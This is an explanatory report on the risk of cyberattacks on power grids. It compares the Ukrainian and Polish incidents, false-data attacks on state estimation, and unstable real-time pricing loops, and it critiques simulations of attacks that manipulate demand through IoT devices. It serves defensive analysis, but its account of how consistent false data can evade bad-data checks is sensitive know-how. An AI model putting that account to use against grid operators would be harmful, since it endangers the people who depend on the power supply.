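| Case | Could the attackers command many devices at once? | Did this disturb the wider grid? | Did the disturbance spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Yes. They opened breakers at dozens of substations. | No sign of a significant disturbance. The lost demand was a tiny share of the national total. | No. The opened breakers account for the outages. |
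| Kyiv, 2016 | In part. They opened breakers at one substation. | The city lost about a fifth of its consumption, but the accounts describe no wider instability. | No reported cascade. |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | In part. They damaged controls at 30 or more sites but did not change the farms' output. | No. | No. |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | No. They stopped equipment at one plant. | No reported effect on grid stability. | No. |

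Researchers call an attack load-altering if it changes the consumption of many devices instead of targeting power stations or substations. None of these cases fits that definition, and none worked through demand response. The Ukrainian attackers operated switching equipment at substations, while those in Poland attacked generating sites and their controls.

The Ukrainian attacks physically changed the load on the grid. When a breaker disconnects a district, demand on the rest of the grid falls as if everyone there had switched off their appliances. The fact that the rest of the grid kept running is therefore evidence that it could absorb a sudden drop in demand, but weak evidence, because the drop in 2015 was so small and a grid that can handle one change in load may not be able to handle a larger or different one.

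Opening a substation breaker cuts customers off immediately, even if the rest of the grid is undisturbed. A load-altering attack that switched on thousands of heaters would cause a blackout only if the extra demand exceeded what the grid's reserves or lines could handle and protective equipment then disconnected customers or power stations.

The Ukrainian attackers did not need any of those later steps, so we can learn little from their success about how likely they are. That evidence has to come from simulated load attacks and from accidental disturbances on real grids. The 225,000 Ukrainian customers did not lose power in a cascade, and their number is not a sound basis for estimating how many people a compromised fleet of thermostats could leave without power.

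### What the attacks show about remote command

The cases are much stronger evidence on the first question in the test, because they show that people outside a company can gain control of equipment at many sites and use it within a short time. In Ukraine the equipment belonged to three companies with three different control systems, which probably made the attack more work but did not prevent it. According to E-ISAC, the attackers seem to have had access for more than six months before the outages, which gave them time to learn each system.

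An aggregator's fleet could be easier to command because its software is designed to send instructions to thousands of devices at once. But the aggregator may limit which commands its software can send, and a home battery may reject a setting outside its safe range. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Polish attacks tested such safeguards.

Getting into a company's network is also not enough to control its equipment. CISA found that intruders had entered three other Ukrainian organisations without disrupting their operations. At the large Polish heat and power plant, attackers spent months inside the network and obtained powerful accounts, but failed to interrupt the heat supply. A count of compromised companies would therefore exaggerate how much equipment attackers could switch, and a better measure is their access to the controls that switch it.

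E-ISAC suggested limiting that access even for a utility's own staff. In its example, one workstation can operate only the breakers in the east of the utility's territory, and another only those in the west. An intruder who takes over one workstation can then affect only half the network. E-ISAC also suggested requiring an operator to confirm important commands.

The same idea applies to household fleets. If each login could command only a tenth of the batteries in California's September 2026 event, and the batteries were similar, an intruder with one login could have changed their 580-megawatt output by about 58 megawatts. The number of devices one login can command may therefore matter more to the risk than the number enrolled in the fleet.

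## How can false data make a correctly working controller do harm?

Limiting what each login can command protects a fleet from an intruder who sends commands, but not from one who changes the information the fleet's controller relies on. If a thermostat's sensor reads 15°C in a 21°C room, the thermostat turns on the heating, as it was designed to. Feeding a controller wrong measurements or prices so that it makes harmful decisions is called false data injection. The attacker doesn't need to control any device directly, because the controller gives the harmful command.

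Most of the research concerns grid control rooms, where operators have long had to deal with faulty meters.

### How operators check their measurements

Meters in substations send a control room thousands of readings of voltage and power flow. Every reading is slightly wrong, and some are badly wrong because a meter or a communication link has failed. Operators therefore use state estimation, in which software works out the condition of the grid that best fits all the measurements together. In its simplified form, the model is

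z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's condition, and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers, based on how the lines connect, that converts any condition of the grid into the readings perfect meters would give. A grid normally has more measurements than unknowns, so the measurements can be checked against one another.

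The software picks the estimate of x that fits the readings most closely, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then subtracts the readings that this estimate predicts from the actual ones to get the residuals. If the square root of the sum of their squares exceeds a threshold, the software flags bad data. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms.

Suppose three equally good meters measure the flow on one line and read 100, 101 and 99 megawatts. The best estimate is their average, 100. The residuals are 0, 1 and −1, and their combined size is about 1.4. If the third meter fails and reads 129, the estimate rises to 110, the residuals become −10, −9 and 19, and their combined size rises to about 23. With a threshold of 5, the software would accept the first set of readings and flag the second. It could then discard the reading with the largest residual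 and re-estimate the flow from the other two.

### Errors that fit together

This test relies on wrong readings disagreeing with right ones. Readings from broken meters usually do, because meters that fail independently rarely agree with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attack can avoid this disagreement if the errors it introduces are consistent with the network model. The altered readings then describe a condition the grid could really be in, so the residuals are no larger than before and the test raises no alarm, however wrong the estimate is.

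In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain that the result assumes an attacker who knows the grid's current configuration. This changes often because of maintenance and faults, and normally only control centres have it. The attacker must also be able to alter readings, either at the meters, many of which are inside protected substations, or before the control room uses them. But on a simulated test grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually needed to alter the readings of only 10 to change the estimate of one chosen quantity to a chosen value.

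A wrong estimate does harm only if someone acts on it, and experienced operators may notice that something is odd. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated the control-room software that uses the estimate to decide how much each power station should produce. Earlier studies found that false data could overload lines, but they used a simplified version of that software. Real control rooms also apply the N-1 rule when they set each station's output, which leaves spare capacity on the lines.

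Chu and colleagues tested false-data attacks on an artificial 2,000-node model of the Texas grid. False data designed around the simplified version of the control room's software overloaded nothing when the fuller version was running, even at peak demand. Even when they assumed an attacker who knew every detail of the software, lines became overloaded only if another component also failed. The attacker would have to cause that failure physically and also control measurements across a large part of the grid.

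This is good evidence that misleading an estimate is much easier than overloading a line, but it comes from one artificial grid and covers only false data that misplace demand without changing the total. An error in the total would affect frequency instead, which the N-1 check on line flows isn't designed to catch.

Researchers have since proposed defences against both the access and the knowledge that the attack requires. Maleki, Pan and colleagues (2024) list three of the main ones in *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*. Operators can protect a chosen set of sensors, so that an attacker can't alter enough readings to keep them consistent. They can train software to recognise unusual patterns that the residual test misses. They can also change the system from time to time (a moving target defence), so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date.

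### Two days of frozen readings

All those results come from mathematics and simulation. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) describes an accident that is the best-documented case of false data making a working grid controller act wrongly.

At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a communication line between an Austrian and a German substation failed. TenneT Germany, one of the country's four transmission grid operators, stopped receiving new readings for four cross-border lines. Its frequency controller, which adjusts power stations to keep its region's exports on schedule, kept using the last total it had received, 723 megawatts flowing to Austria.

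German wind output then dropped from 34 gigawatts to 4, and the real flow reversed until Germany was importing up to 330 megawatts on the same lines. The controller was overestimating exports by as much as 1,000 megawatts, and it responded to the apparent surplus by reducing generation. This created a real shortage, but TenneT's control room showed a balanced grid. The frequency across continental Europe averaged about 0.03 Hz below normal for 44 hours.

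TenneT's controller received two values for each line as a safeguard, but both were copies of the same frozen reading, so they matched when staff compared them on the afternoon of 10 January. That night staff phoned neighbouring operators to compare flows. Those matched too, because TenneT's staff were reading from other meters that still worked. State estimation also used the working meters and gave correct results throughout. Staff found the fault the next morning, when they compared the controller's inputs with the measured flows on the lines. ENTSO-E recommended standards for detecting frozen values and a check of whether backup measurements were independent.

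At 21:02 on 10 January, the frequency fell to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation in continental Europe since 2006. The French operator automatically cut about 1,700 megawatts of demand from industrial customers who had agreed to such cuts, and the frequency recovered within minutes. Nearly all the fast reserves were in use by then. ENTSO-E judged that the grid could not have withstood another large disturbance without further measures such as cutting off more customers. Under the three-part test, the false data helped to disturb a continental grid, but the disturbance did not spread.

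The false data's share of the blame is disputed. Frequency in Europe often dips on the hour in the evening, when power stations change their output to follow new market schedules, and ENTSO-E's main recommendations were about these dips. Eurelectric (2019), which represents the electricity industry, objected that the frozen readings were the actual cause and the hourly dip had only made things worse. By ENTSO-E's figures, the frozen readings accounted for about 0.06 Hz of the 0.192 Hz deviation, or just under a third. The market dip therefore accounted for more, but such dips happen every day, and none since 2006 had taken the frequency so low. The false data probably turned an ordinary dip into an exceptional one. ENTSO-E's follow-up, *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*, similarly concludes that such deviations are usually small and become a threat when combined with something else.

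### Prices can swing without an attacker

In demand response, the price that customers' devices react to can also be false, and so can the meter reading that the operator uses to check how much electricity each customer used. A car charger that receives a false low price will start charging. An AI agent in charge of the same car might do the same, even without prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in its input for an instruction.

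Correct prices can also cause problems. The operator sets a price based on recent demand, customers respond, and their response changes the demand used to set the next price. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) showed in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* that this loop can be unstable even if nobody interferes with it.

In an invented example, power stations produce 50 megawatts more and customers use 40 megawatts less for every $1 increase in price. Demand is 100 megawatts above its balanced level. The operator assumes it will stay there and raises the price by $2, enough for power stations to supply the extra 100 megawatts. But customers also respond to the higher price, and demand falls to 80 megawatts below the balanced level. The operator then lowers the price too much, and demand rises to 64 megawatts above the balanced level. Each deviation is 0.8 times the size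 of the last, in the opposite direction, because 40 divided by 50 is 0.8, so the swings shrink. If customers instead cut their use by 60 megawatts per dollar, the multiple is 1.2 and the swings grow.

| Period | Deviation at a multiple of 0.8 (MW) | Deviation at a multiple of 1.2 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | +100 | +100 |
| 1 | −80 | −120 |
| 2 | +64 | +144 |
| 3 | −51 | −173 |
| 4 | +41 | +207 |
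| 5 | −33 | −249 |

The swings can't grow forever, because prices are capped and customers have only so many devices to switch, but they can settle into repeated, abrupt jumps between the limits.

Roozbehani and colleagues express the multiple as customers' elasticity divided by producers', taken at the price where this ratio is highest. Elasticity is the percentage by which demand or supply changes when the price changes by 1%. If the ratio is below one, the loop is stable. Their upper limit on the loop's volatility is proportional to 1 / (1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5. If the ratio is above one, the loop may be unstable, but one of their examples has a ratio of 2 and still settles down.

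They also simulated a day in markets where the price changed every five minutes. In one market, where most of the demand responded to price, volatility was about 51 times as high as when customers did not see the wholesale price. In another, with less responsive customers, it was 2.3 times as high. Putting only a small share of customers on such prices would not severely destabilise the market, but batteries and automated devices make customers more responsive, which moves the ratio towards instability. The model assumes that lines never fill up and reserves never run out, so it provides evidence about swings in price and demand but cannot show whether a grid would fail.

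### Corrupted prices in simulations

Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, first simulated the same problem without an attacker, in a neighbourhood network of 1,405 houses with a new price every half hour. When the operator based each price on the last period's demand, the price swung between its lowest and highest permitted values. Demand reached 10 megawatts within hours, compared with roughly 1.3 to 2.2 megawatts at ordinary prices, and overloaded four lines.

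They then designed a pricing rule that also accounts for customers' reactions. In the unstable version of the invented example, a $1 price rise makes power stations produce 50 megawatts more and customers use 60 megawatts less, so it closes a gap of 110 megawatts. An operator facing a 110-megawatt shortage should therefore raise the price by $1, not by the $2.20 it would take for power stations to fill the gap alone. A setting between 0 and 1, called η, controls how strongly the price reacts. Each period multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.5 the error disappears in one step. At 0.2 and 0.8 it shrinks by 40% each period, but at 0.8 it also alternates between shortage and surplus.

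Tan and colleagues used this stable rule to study two kinds of corrupted price. In the first, customers received the true price multiplied by a fixed factor. The loop could become unstable only if the factor lowered the price, because customers in the model then reacted more strongly than the operator expected. Inflated prices cost customers money but left the loop stable. In the second, customers received out-of-date prices, and the loop stayed stable unless more than half of them were affected. A lower η made the system more resistant to both kinds of corruption but slower to adapt to real changes in demand.

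In the worst simulated case, equipment exceeded its rating by up to 350%. Tan and colleagues write that such an overload would trip circuit breakers and cause regional blackouts. The regional blackouts are an inference, because the model covered one neighbourhood and not the transmission grid that supplies it. The simulation is therefore evidence that corrupted prices could cause a local outage, but not that the outage would spread. The study also assumed that the attacker could reach the meters, and it left out batteries and customers who shift their use to another time.

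Giraldo, Cárdenas and Quijano (2014), in *Attenuating the Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, pointed out that an attacker who can change prices has no reason to limit the changes to a fixed factor or a fixed delay. They modelled attacks that used any false price within set limits, as well as false meter readings, which can mislead the operator into sending everyone the wrong price. In most of their cases, the loop amplified the effect of false prices on the gap between supply and demand but dampened their effect on the operator's own price, so an operator who watched only the price might notice little.

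Their defences mostly change the loop. A filter can smooth out rapid changes in the price before customers receive it. The operator can choose how often to update the price and how strongly it reacts, or use a controller that estimates the disturbance and corrects for it. A separate detector can alert staff when demand is unusual. The filter and the gentler settings would also help against swings that nobody intended.

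### A price loop in operation

The Netherlands already has a loop of this kind. TenneT's *Electricity market* describes how the grid operator publishes prices for imbalances in near real time. Companies responsible for balancing their own customers' supply and demand can earn money by deliberately going out of balance when this helps the grid, which is called passive balancing. The operator gets help without having to order it, but doesn't know in advance how much will arrive.

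According to *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, a study in Delft University of Technology's repository, so many companies that manage home batteries took up the practice at once that the system started to oscillate. The prices were correct and each company responded to them sensibly, but their combined response was too large.

TenneT's attempts to fix this suggest that such loops are hard to tune. Spectral, an energy technology company, reports that TenneT lengthened the delay before publishing its balancing data from two minutes to five because it increasingly had to correct in both directions within the same settlement period. Such periods were just as common with the longer delay, and TenneT reversed the change and began adjusting the software that calls on its reserves instead. This is weak evidence about the general effect of delays, because it is one company's account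 and other things in the market changed at the same time. It does fit the simulations in one respect, since giving customers older information would not obviously make their responses steadier.

Recent proposals would change the price itself. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) proposes a price that also accounts for congestion, because companies that respond to the same price at once can strain the connection between local and national grids. It tests the idea in a simulation of part of the Dutch network. In Sweden, the foreword to Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb's *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (2026) emphasises prices that companies can predict and interpret.

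For fleets under direct control, Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest comparing the grid operator's original request with the commands an aggregator sends to its devices. If the operator asked for 50 megawatts and the commands add up to 500, software could block them. This check would catch an aggregator's controller acting on a false price or reading, but not an error in the operator's own data, because the commands would match the operator's mistaken request.

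## Do simulations show that coordinated load changes can cause a blackout?

Researchers can't test load-altering attacks on a working grid, so they simulate them on model grids. The simulated effects range from a small dip in frequency to the failure of most of a national grid. Much of the difference comes from how each model represents protective equipment.

The simulations all begin with an attacker who already controls the devices, so they are evidence about disturbance and spread but not about command.

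### The first models

Mohsenian-Rad and Leon-Garcia introduced the idea of load altering attacks in *Distributed Internet-based Load Altering Attacks against Smart Power Grids* (2011). They defined such an attack as an attempt to change internet-accessible loads, usually by increasing them, to overload circuits or upset the balance between supply and demand. They thought three kinds of load were exposed: data centres, appliances that a utility switches directly, and appliances that respond to the electricity price. One Florida utility could already directly control 1,000 megawatts of household load through 800,000 remote switches.

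The simulation used a standard 24-node test grid, where a node is a point at which lines, power stations or customers connect. When all the exposed loads rose to their maximum, one line carried more than 440 megawatts, above its limit of 400. Securing a well-chosen part of the exposed load kept every line within its limit, at about a tenth of the cost of securing all of it. The model left out frequency and protective relays, so it can't show whether the overloaded line would have disconnected or what would have happened next.

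In *Grid Shock*, Dabrowski, Ullrich and Weippl (2017) simulated sudden increases in load on a simplified model of the grid that covers most of continental Europe. They noted that an attacker wouldn't need demand response, because ordinary computers, screens and printers also draw more power when software makes them work harder. A large enough simulated increase pushed the frequency down to 49 Hz, where load shedding begins on that grid. The frequency fell faster when the spinning generators stored less energy, as the formula for its rate of change predicts.

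Dabrowski and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it disconnected any customers, power stations or transmission lines. Load shedding meets that definition even though its purpose is to prevent a collapse. They noted that almost all large outages had involved cascades, but they did not simulate cascades, because that would have required detailed data on lines across the whole grid.

### Two alarming figures

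Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, did look at what might happen after the first disconnection. They concluded that a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) made up of air conditioners, heaters and other high-power appliances could cause local outages and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. They called this kind of attack "manipulation of demand via IoT" (internet of things), or MadIoT.

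In a model of the western US grid, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. In a model of Poland's grid, a 1% rise led to 263 line failures that affected 86% of the load.

The results came from different kinds of simulation. The western US model had only nine nodes and three generators, and tracked frequency from moment to moment. The Polish model had 3,120 nodes and calculated how much power each line would carry after the load change, but did not track frequency. Neither model could show how a fall in frequency would change line flows, or how losing a line would affect frequency.

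A 30% jump would be extraordinary on any grid, so the small model's failure is not very surprising. The Polish result was much harder to explain, because grids are supposed to withstand the sudden loss of a large power station.

### Why modelling protection changed the result

Huang and colleagues replied in 2019 that the earlier simulations had left out or simplified the equipment meant to stop such failures. They demonstrated this by raising demand by 15% in the same nine-node model and calculating the consequences in three ways.

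1. **Line flows only.** One line carries more than its rated capacity. Under the rule in the Polish simulation, it fails at once. The result is the loss of one line.
2. **Frequency without load shedding.** The generators can't supply the extra demand, so the frequency falls below 58 Hz. After two seconds below that level, relays disconnect all three generators. The result is a complete blackout.
3. **Frequency with load shedding, followed by line flows.** At 59.3 Hz, relays disconnect 5% of demand. The frequency keeps falling, and at 58.9 Hz they raise the total to 15%. The fall stops there and no generator disconnects. Because demand is lower, the overloaded line also drops back within its limit. The result is that some customers lose power but every line and generator stays in service.

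Load shedding worked because it began before the frequency fell far enough for generators to disconnect. It removed about as much demand as the simulated attack had added, which restored the balance between supply and demand and relieved the line. But the relays that shed load can't distinguish a hijacked heater from any other load, so many of the customers who lost power would have had nothing to do with the attack.

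The treatment of time also mattered. In the Polish simulation, a line failed as soon as its flow exceeded its rated capacity. Real lines can carry more than that for a while, and operators sometimes let them do so in an emergency. Huang and colleagues used the formula for a commercial relay:

T = 0.05 × 0.14 / ((I / I0)^0.02 − 1)

Here T is the delay in seconds before the relay disconnects the line, I is the current, and I0 is the current at which the relay starts timing. The researchers set I0 at twice the line's rated limit, so the relay never disconnects a line carrying less than that. It disconnects the line after about 3.7 seconds if the current is 10% above I0, and after about 0.9 seconds if the current is 50% above I0.

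Suppose a line has a rated capacity of 600 megawatts and is carrying 597. If demand rises by 1% everywhere, the line will carry about 603 megawatts. Under the rule in the Polish simulation, it fails and its power moves to neighbouring lines, some of which may then exceed their own limits and fail too. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, the line stays in service until it carries about 1,200 megawatts. If many lines are nearly full, the same 1% rise can therefore black out a country in the first model and have almost no effect in the second.

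The relay rule may underestimate line failures over longer periods. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can then fail by touching a tree or the ground, but their model leaves this out. The relay rule is more realistic than the Polish rule for the first minute of a disturbance, but it is less informative about the following hour.

### The same test on a real grid

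Huang and colleagues then simulated a real regional grid in North America with more than 5,000 nodes, which they could not name because they had promised its operator confidentiality. The model followed the frequency until the grid settled, then calculated the line flows and voltages and found which relay would act next. It disconnected the equipment that relay controlled and repeated both calculations until nothing more failed.

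After a 1% rise in demand, the frequency dipped from 60 Hz to about 59.88 Hz and no protective equipment acted. After a 10% rise, load shedding disconnected 5% of demand, the frequency stopped falling, and no more lines overloaded.

None of the cases caused a system-wide blackout, but the most severe ones seriously disrupted the grid. A 30% rise in demand set off three rounds of load shedding, which cut up to a quarter of demand. Different parts of the grid also began to run at different frequencies, so it had in effect split into islands, though its generators stayed connected. A 30% fall in demand raised the frequency until relays disconnected a quarter of the generation, and the frequency then settled close to 60 Hz.

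*Grid Shock* could not have shown the split, because its frequency model treated all the generators on a grid as one machine. In the larger model, some areas had generation to spare while others were short, so their frequencies moved apart.

The researchers also tried raising demand and then lowering it. This made the frequency overshoot, but no generators disconnected immediately. They pointed out that an attacker who kept repeating such changes would lose devices, because each round of load shedding would also cut power to some of them.

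A 30% rise in demand on this grid would take about 24 million air conditioners responding at the same moment, so the case is useful as a stress test but a poor guide to what an attacker could control. Even without a full blackout, losing a quarter of demand would leave a great many people without power, and a grid split into islands is less able to withstand its next fault.

### Was the Polish model secure to begin with?

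Huang and colleagues suspected that the modelled Polish grid did not meet the N-1 rule. For comparison, they noted that Texas keeps enough reserves to cover the simultaneous loss of two nuclear units, or almost 4% of its peak demand. They also argued that a 1% rise in demand spread across a country would add only about 1% to the flow on most lines, which is unlikely to make a relay act immediately.

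This argument is strong, but it is inferred from the Polish result, not tested in a new simulation of the Polish grid. The comparison with Texas also concerns reserves, while the Polish failures were on lines. The model's lines may have been too heavily loaded at the start, the rule for disconnecting them may have been too strict, or both. Either way, the 86% figure should not serve as an estimate of what a 1% change would do to Poland today.

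Huang and colleagues' result depends on operators following the N-1 rule and on protective equipment working as intended. They acknowledge that some blackouts began when operators believed they were following the rule but a wrongly configured device failed to act. Protective equipment also failed in the 2023 disturbance near Stockholm. A model in which every relay works can't show how often protective equipment will fail during an attack.

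### An attacker who knows the grid

The 2019 simulations assumed that the hijacked devices were spread evenly across the grid and that the attacker ignored the grid's condition. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) challenged these assumptions in *MaDIoT 2.0*. They argued that an attacker who knew more about the grid and its current state could mount more sophisticated attacks, and that existing protection was therefore a weaker safeguard than the 2019 reply, which Cardenas had co-written, had suggested.

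Rodríguez-Pérez, Matanza Domingo and colleagues (2023) report in *Confronting the Threat* that Shekari and colleagues' informed attacks caused widespread blackouts in 67% to 91% of simulations on a 39-node model of New England's grid. But they found it unclear what Shekari and colleagues had counted as a success, so those rates may include attacks that disconnected a single district as well as attacks that blacked out a whole region. They also doubted that many attackers would have the necessary knowledge and resources.

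Researchers also disagree about how much an attacker could know. *MaDIoT 3.0* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Matanza and colleagues, 2025) calls the informed attacker a strong assumption, because operators usually protect the relevant information well. Maleki and colleagues think attackers could learn or infer a good deal about a grid, but consider it unrealistic that an outsider could monitor every aspect of it. Simulations can't settle this, because a grid model doesn't represent how well operators keep information private.

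### Some grids fail in other ways

*Confronting the Threat* compared the New England model with a simplified 66-node model of the European grid, using the same kinds of protection in both. The simulated attackers had no special knowledge of either grid. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it caused any protective disconnection.

With the largest fleets tested, every attack on the New England model met this standard. On the European model, at most about 30% did, even in the worst-affected region. But the successful attacks on the European model did more damage, disconnecting an average of about 940 megawatts of demand and 1,500 megawatts of generation, compared with 980 megawatts of demand and no generation in New England.

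In the most damaging New England case, the frequency fell by 1 Hz in about two seconds, and load shedding stopped the fall by disconnecting roughly as much demand as the attack had added. In the most damaging case in the European model, the frequency hardly changed at first, but several seconds later the generators in one region fell out of step with the rest and the voltage collapsed. Protective equipment eventually stabilised the grid, but by then demand was about 20% lower than before the attack. The researchers noted that modelling further kinds of protection might have changed the outcome.

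This complicates the explanation Huang and colleagues gave with their nine-node example. Under-frequency load shedding works well when the main problem is a grid-wide power shortage, but it may act too late when voltage is collapsing in one region and the frequency still looks normal. Huang and colleagues did include voltage protection in the larger model behind their main result, but that model covers only one grid.

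*MaDIoT 3.0* added many small solar installations to the worst-affected region of the European model, enough to supply 10% of its demand. Attacks that increased demand then succeeded significantly less often. The solar panels replaced some conventional generation and added no inertia, and low inertia makes a grid more sensitive to sudden imbalances. But the main danger in this region was low voltage, and the installations had raised the starting voltage by about 1% on average.

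### Britain and Sweden

In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) used a 36-zone model of Great Britain's transmission grid, published by the grid's operator, because it was closer to a working grid than the standard test models. It had about 40 gigawatts of demand. They added large batteries that respond quickly to changes in frequency, which they believed no earlier study of load-altering attacks had done.

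The modelled grid withstood large sudden increases in demand, up to a limit. The fast batteries raised that limit, and those that continuously steadied the frequency did better than those meant mainly for major faults. An increase in stages disturbed the grid less than one that came all at once, because generators and batteries had more time to respond.

In the cases that reached the limit, Maksud and Lakshminarayana report that the first stage of load shedding disconnected customers making up 5% of demand, and the frequency then settled. They describe the limit as a threshold for cascading failures, but under the three-part test this outcome is a serious disturbance, not a cascade. Their model is also partly out of date because it draws on a 2013 planning document. Britain's operator has since reduced the minimum inertia it aims to maintain, from 140 GW·s in 2022 to 96 GW·s.

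Myrén and colleagues reached the more worrying conclusion that Sweden's flexible devices could already be enough to disrupt the national grid, although an attacker would need to control a substantial share of them. They represented the Swedish grid with the nine-node model and checked it against three real losses of supply. For the April 2023 disturbance, the model's frequency fell to 49.17 Hz, close to the 49.3 Hz the operator recorded. However, the model recovered much faster than the real grid.

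The close match supports the model but also weakens the conclusion, because in all three incidents the frequency stayed well above 48.8 Hz, where load shedding begins on the Nordic grid. Myrén and colleagues treat anything below 49.5 Hz as a threat to stability, so they can count an event as disruptive even if the grid recovers without disconnecting any customers.

They also tested a sudden change in the output of the country's large batteries, which would raise the frequency. Without reserves, the frequency left its normal range. It stayed within that range when they accounted for the reserves that operators hold for such an event, assuming they respond instantly. The model had no line limits or protective relays, so it could not show whether any of these disturbances would spread. The researchers list adding both as future work.

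### Searching for rare failures

In their 2025 survey, Maleki and colleagues agree with the 2019 reply's main point that early studies overlooked protection, which can prevent large cascades, although this means shedding load or splitting the grid. But they also describe later studies that included protection and the N-1 rule and still produced cascading failures, especially when the simulated load changed repeatedly instead of once.

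These results may be compatible, because the later studies used methods that search a huge number of possible load changes for the few that cause trouble. Maksud and Lakshminarayana explain that such methods are necessary because the N-1 rule makes grids resilient to most large changes.

If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 possible load changes caused a cascade, a researcher who simulated 1,000 at random would have about a 90% chance of missing every harmful one (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). A few simulations without a blackout are therefore weak evidence that none is possible. Finding a blackout after a long search is equally weak evidence that one is likely, because an attacker who chose at random would usually miss it too. The likelihood depends heavily on how well the attacker knows the grid.

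Most of this research concerns the high-voltage transmission grid, although a local outage may well be the more realistic danger. Local networks often have only one route to each customer and do not have to meet the N-1 rule, so an overload can cut off a neighbourhood without endangering the rest of the country. Maleki and colleagues report that recent studies have found low voltages and overloaded lines in local networks. In some simulations, the breaker that connects the local network to the transmission grid opens and stops the problem from spreading. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues say the main limitation of their 2023 study and of earlier work is that they leave out local networks.

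The table compares the main simulations. It omits Shekari and colleagues because of the doubt about what their success rates measure.

| Study | Model | Protections represented | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsenian-Rad and Leon-Garcia | 24-node test grid | None, only limits on line flows | One overloaded line |
| Dabrowski and colleagues | Simplified frequency model of continental Europe | Automatic reserves, with load shedding as the end point | Load shedding; cascades not studied |
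| Soltan and colleagues, frequency | 9-node model of the western US | Generators disconnect, but no load shedding | All generators disconnected |
| Soltan and colleagues, line flows | 3,120-node model of Poland | Lines fail as soon as they are overloaded | 263 line failures, affecting 86% of load |
| Huang and colleagues | Real North American grid with over 5,000 nodes | Load shedding, and relays for generators, lines and voltage | Load shedding or islands in the severe cases; no system-wide blackout |
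| Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, New England | 39-node model | Load shedding, and relays for voltage and high frequency | Frequent but limited load shedding |
| Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, Europe | 66-node model | Same as for New England | Fewer disconnections, but a regional voltage collapse in the worst case |
| Maksud and Lakshminarayana | 36-zone model of Great Britain | Load shedding and fast batteries | Large changes tolerated up to a limit, then load shedding |
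| Myrén and colleagues | 9-node stand-in for Sweden | No relays or line limits | Frequency outside its normal range; cascades not tested |

The two most extreme outcomes, both in *BlackIoT*, come from models with no load shedding or with lines that fail at the first overload. Among the simulations in the table with fuller protection, the worst result is the voltage collapse in the simplified European model. The evidence is fairly strong that a large enough coordinated change could make a grid cut off some of its customers. The evidence that it could black out a whole grid is much weaker, since that seems to require an unusually vulnerable grid, a well-informed attacker or protective equipment that fails.

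### A 92.1% chance of a major attack

None of these simulations estimates the probability of an attack. Centrii, a London company, has tried to do so for grid batteries. According to *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* (Zorz, 2026), the company calculates a 92.1% chance that a single major attack will have affected at least a million people by 2031. The figure drops to 61.4% if operators have to meet an industrial security standard and rehearse for such an attack every quarter.

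Centrii calculated these figures with a Monte Carlo simulation. It ran a model 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs and counted how often an event occurred. The inputs included assumed rates at which attackers gain control of systems, a 15% annual improvement in attackers' abilities, and annual growth of 25% to 35% in installed storage.

With 10,000 runs, random variation would usually change the result by no more than about half a percentage point, which explains how Centrii can quote a figure to one decimal place. That margin covers only random variation. More runs would narrow it but would not correct any errors in the model's inputs.

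A simpler calculation shows how much depends on them. If the chance of a major attack is p every year, the chance of at least one in five years is

1 − (1 − p)^5

A five-year chance of 92.1% requires an annual chance, p, of about 40%. An annual chance of 17% gives roughly the lower of Centrii's two figures, 5% gives 23% over five years, and 1% gives 5%. No attack of this kind has ever happened, so there is no record to help choose among these values.

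Centrii's model is more complicated because the danger grows over time, but the initial risk can't be worked out from growth rates. Over five years, a 15% annual gain doubles attackers' abilities, and the assumed growth in storage multiplies capacity by between 3 and 4.5. If the annual risk rose in proportion to both, it would become six to nine times as high. That would be alarming if the initial risk were 5%, but much less so if it were 0.01%.

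Zorz similarly warns that the simulation's results reflect its inputs at least as much as they reflect the grid. He also found that the company's document gives two estimates of how many batteries an attacker would need, about a hundredfold apart, and does not reconcile them. One is for a regional test network and the other is for a whole grid. In his view, the number of batteries is the wrong measure anyway, because a much smaller number of companies and manufacturers' platforms control them.

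## Have fleets of devices disturbed a grid without an attacker?

Grid operators and regulators have investigated several events in which many separately owned devices disconnected within seconds of one another without a command. The devices had similar settings, and a single disturbance reached all of them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning that many devices fail at once from a shared cause, such as a setting, a supplier or a piece of software. Unlike several of the simulations, the investigations can also show whether a disturbance spread.

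### German solar panels and the 50.2 Hz limit

Solar panels produce direct current, which devices called inverters convert into the alternating current that a grid carries. German inverters used to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. While there were few panels, this was a sensible way to reduce a surplus of power. By the first half of 2011, solar power made up more than 3.5% of the country's electricity generation, according to *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a presentation by FNN, the German body that writes technical rules for power networks. The share was much higher at midday in summer, because the average includes nights, when panels produce nothing.

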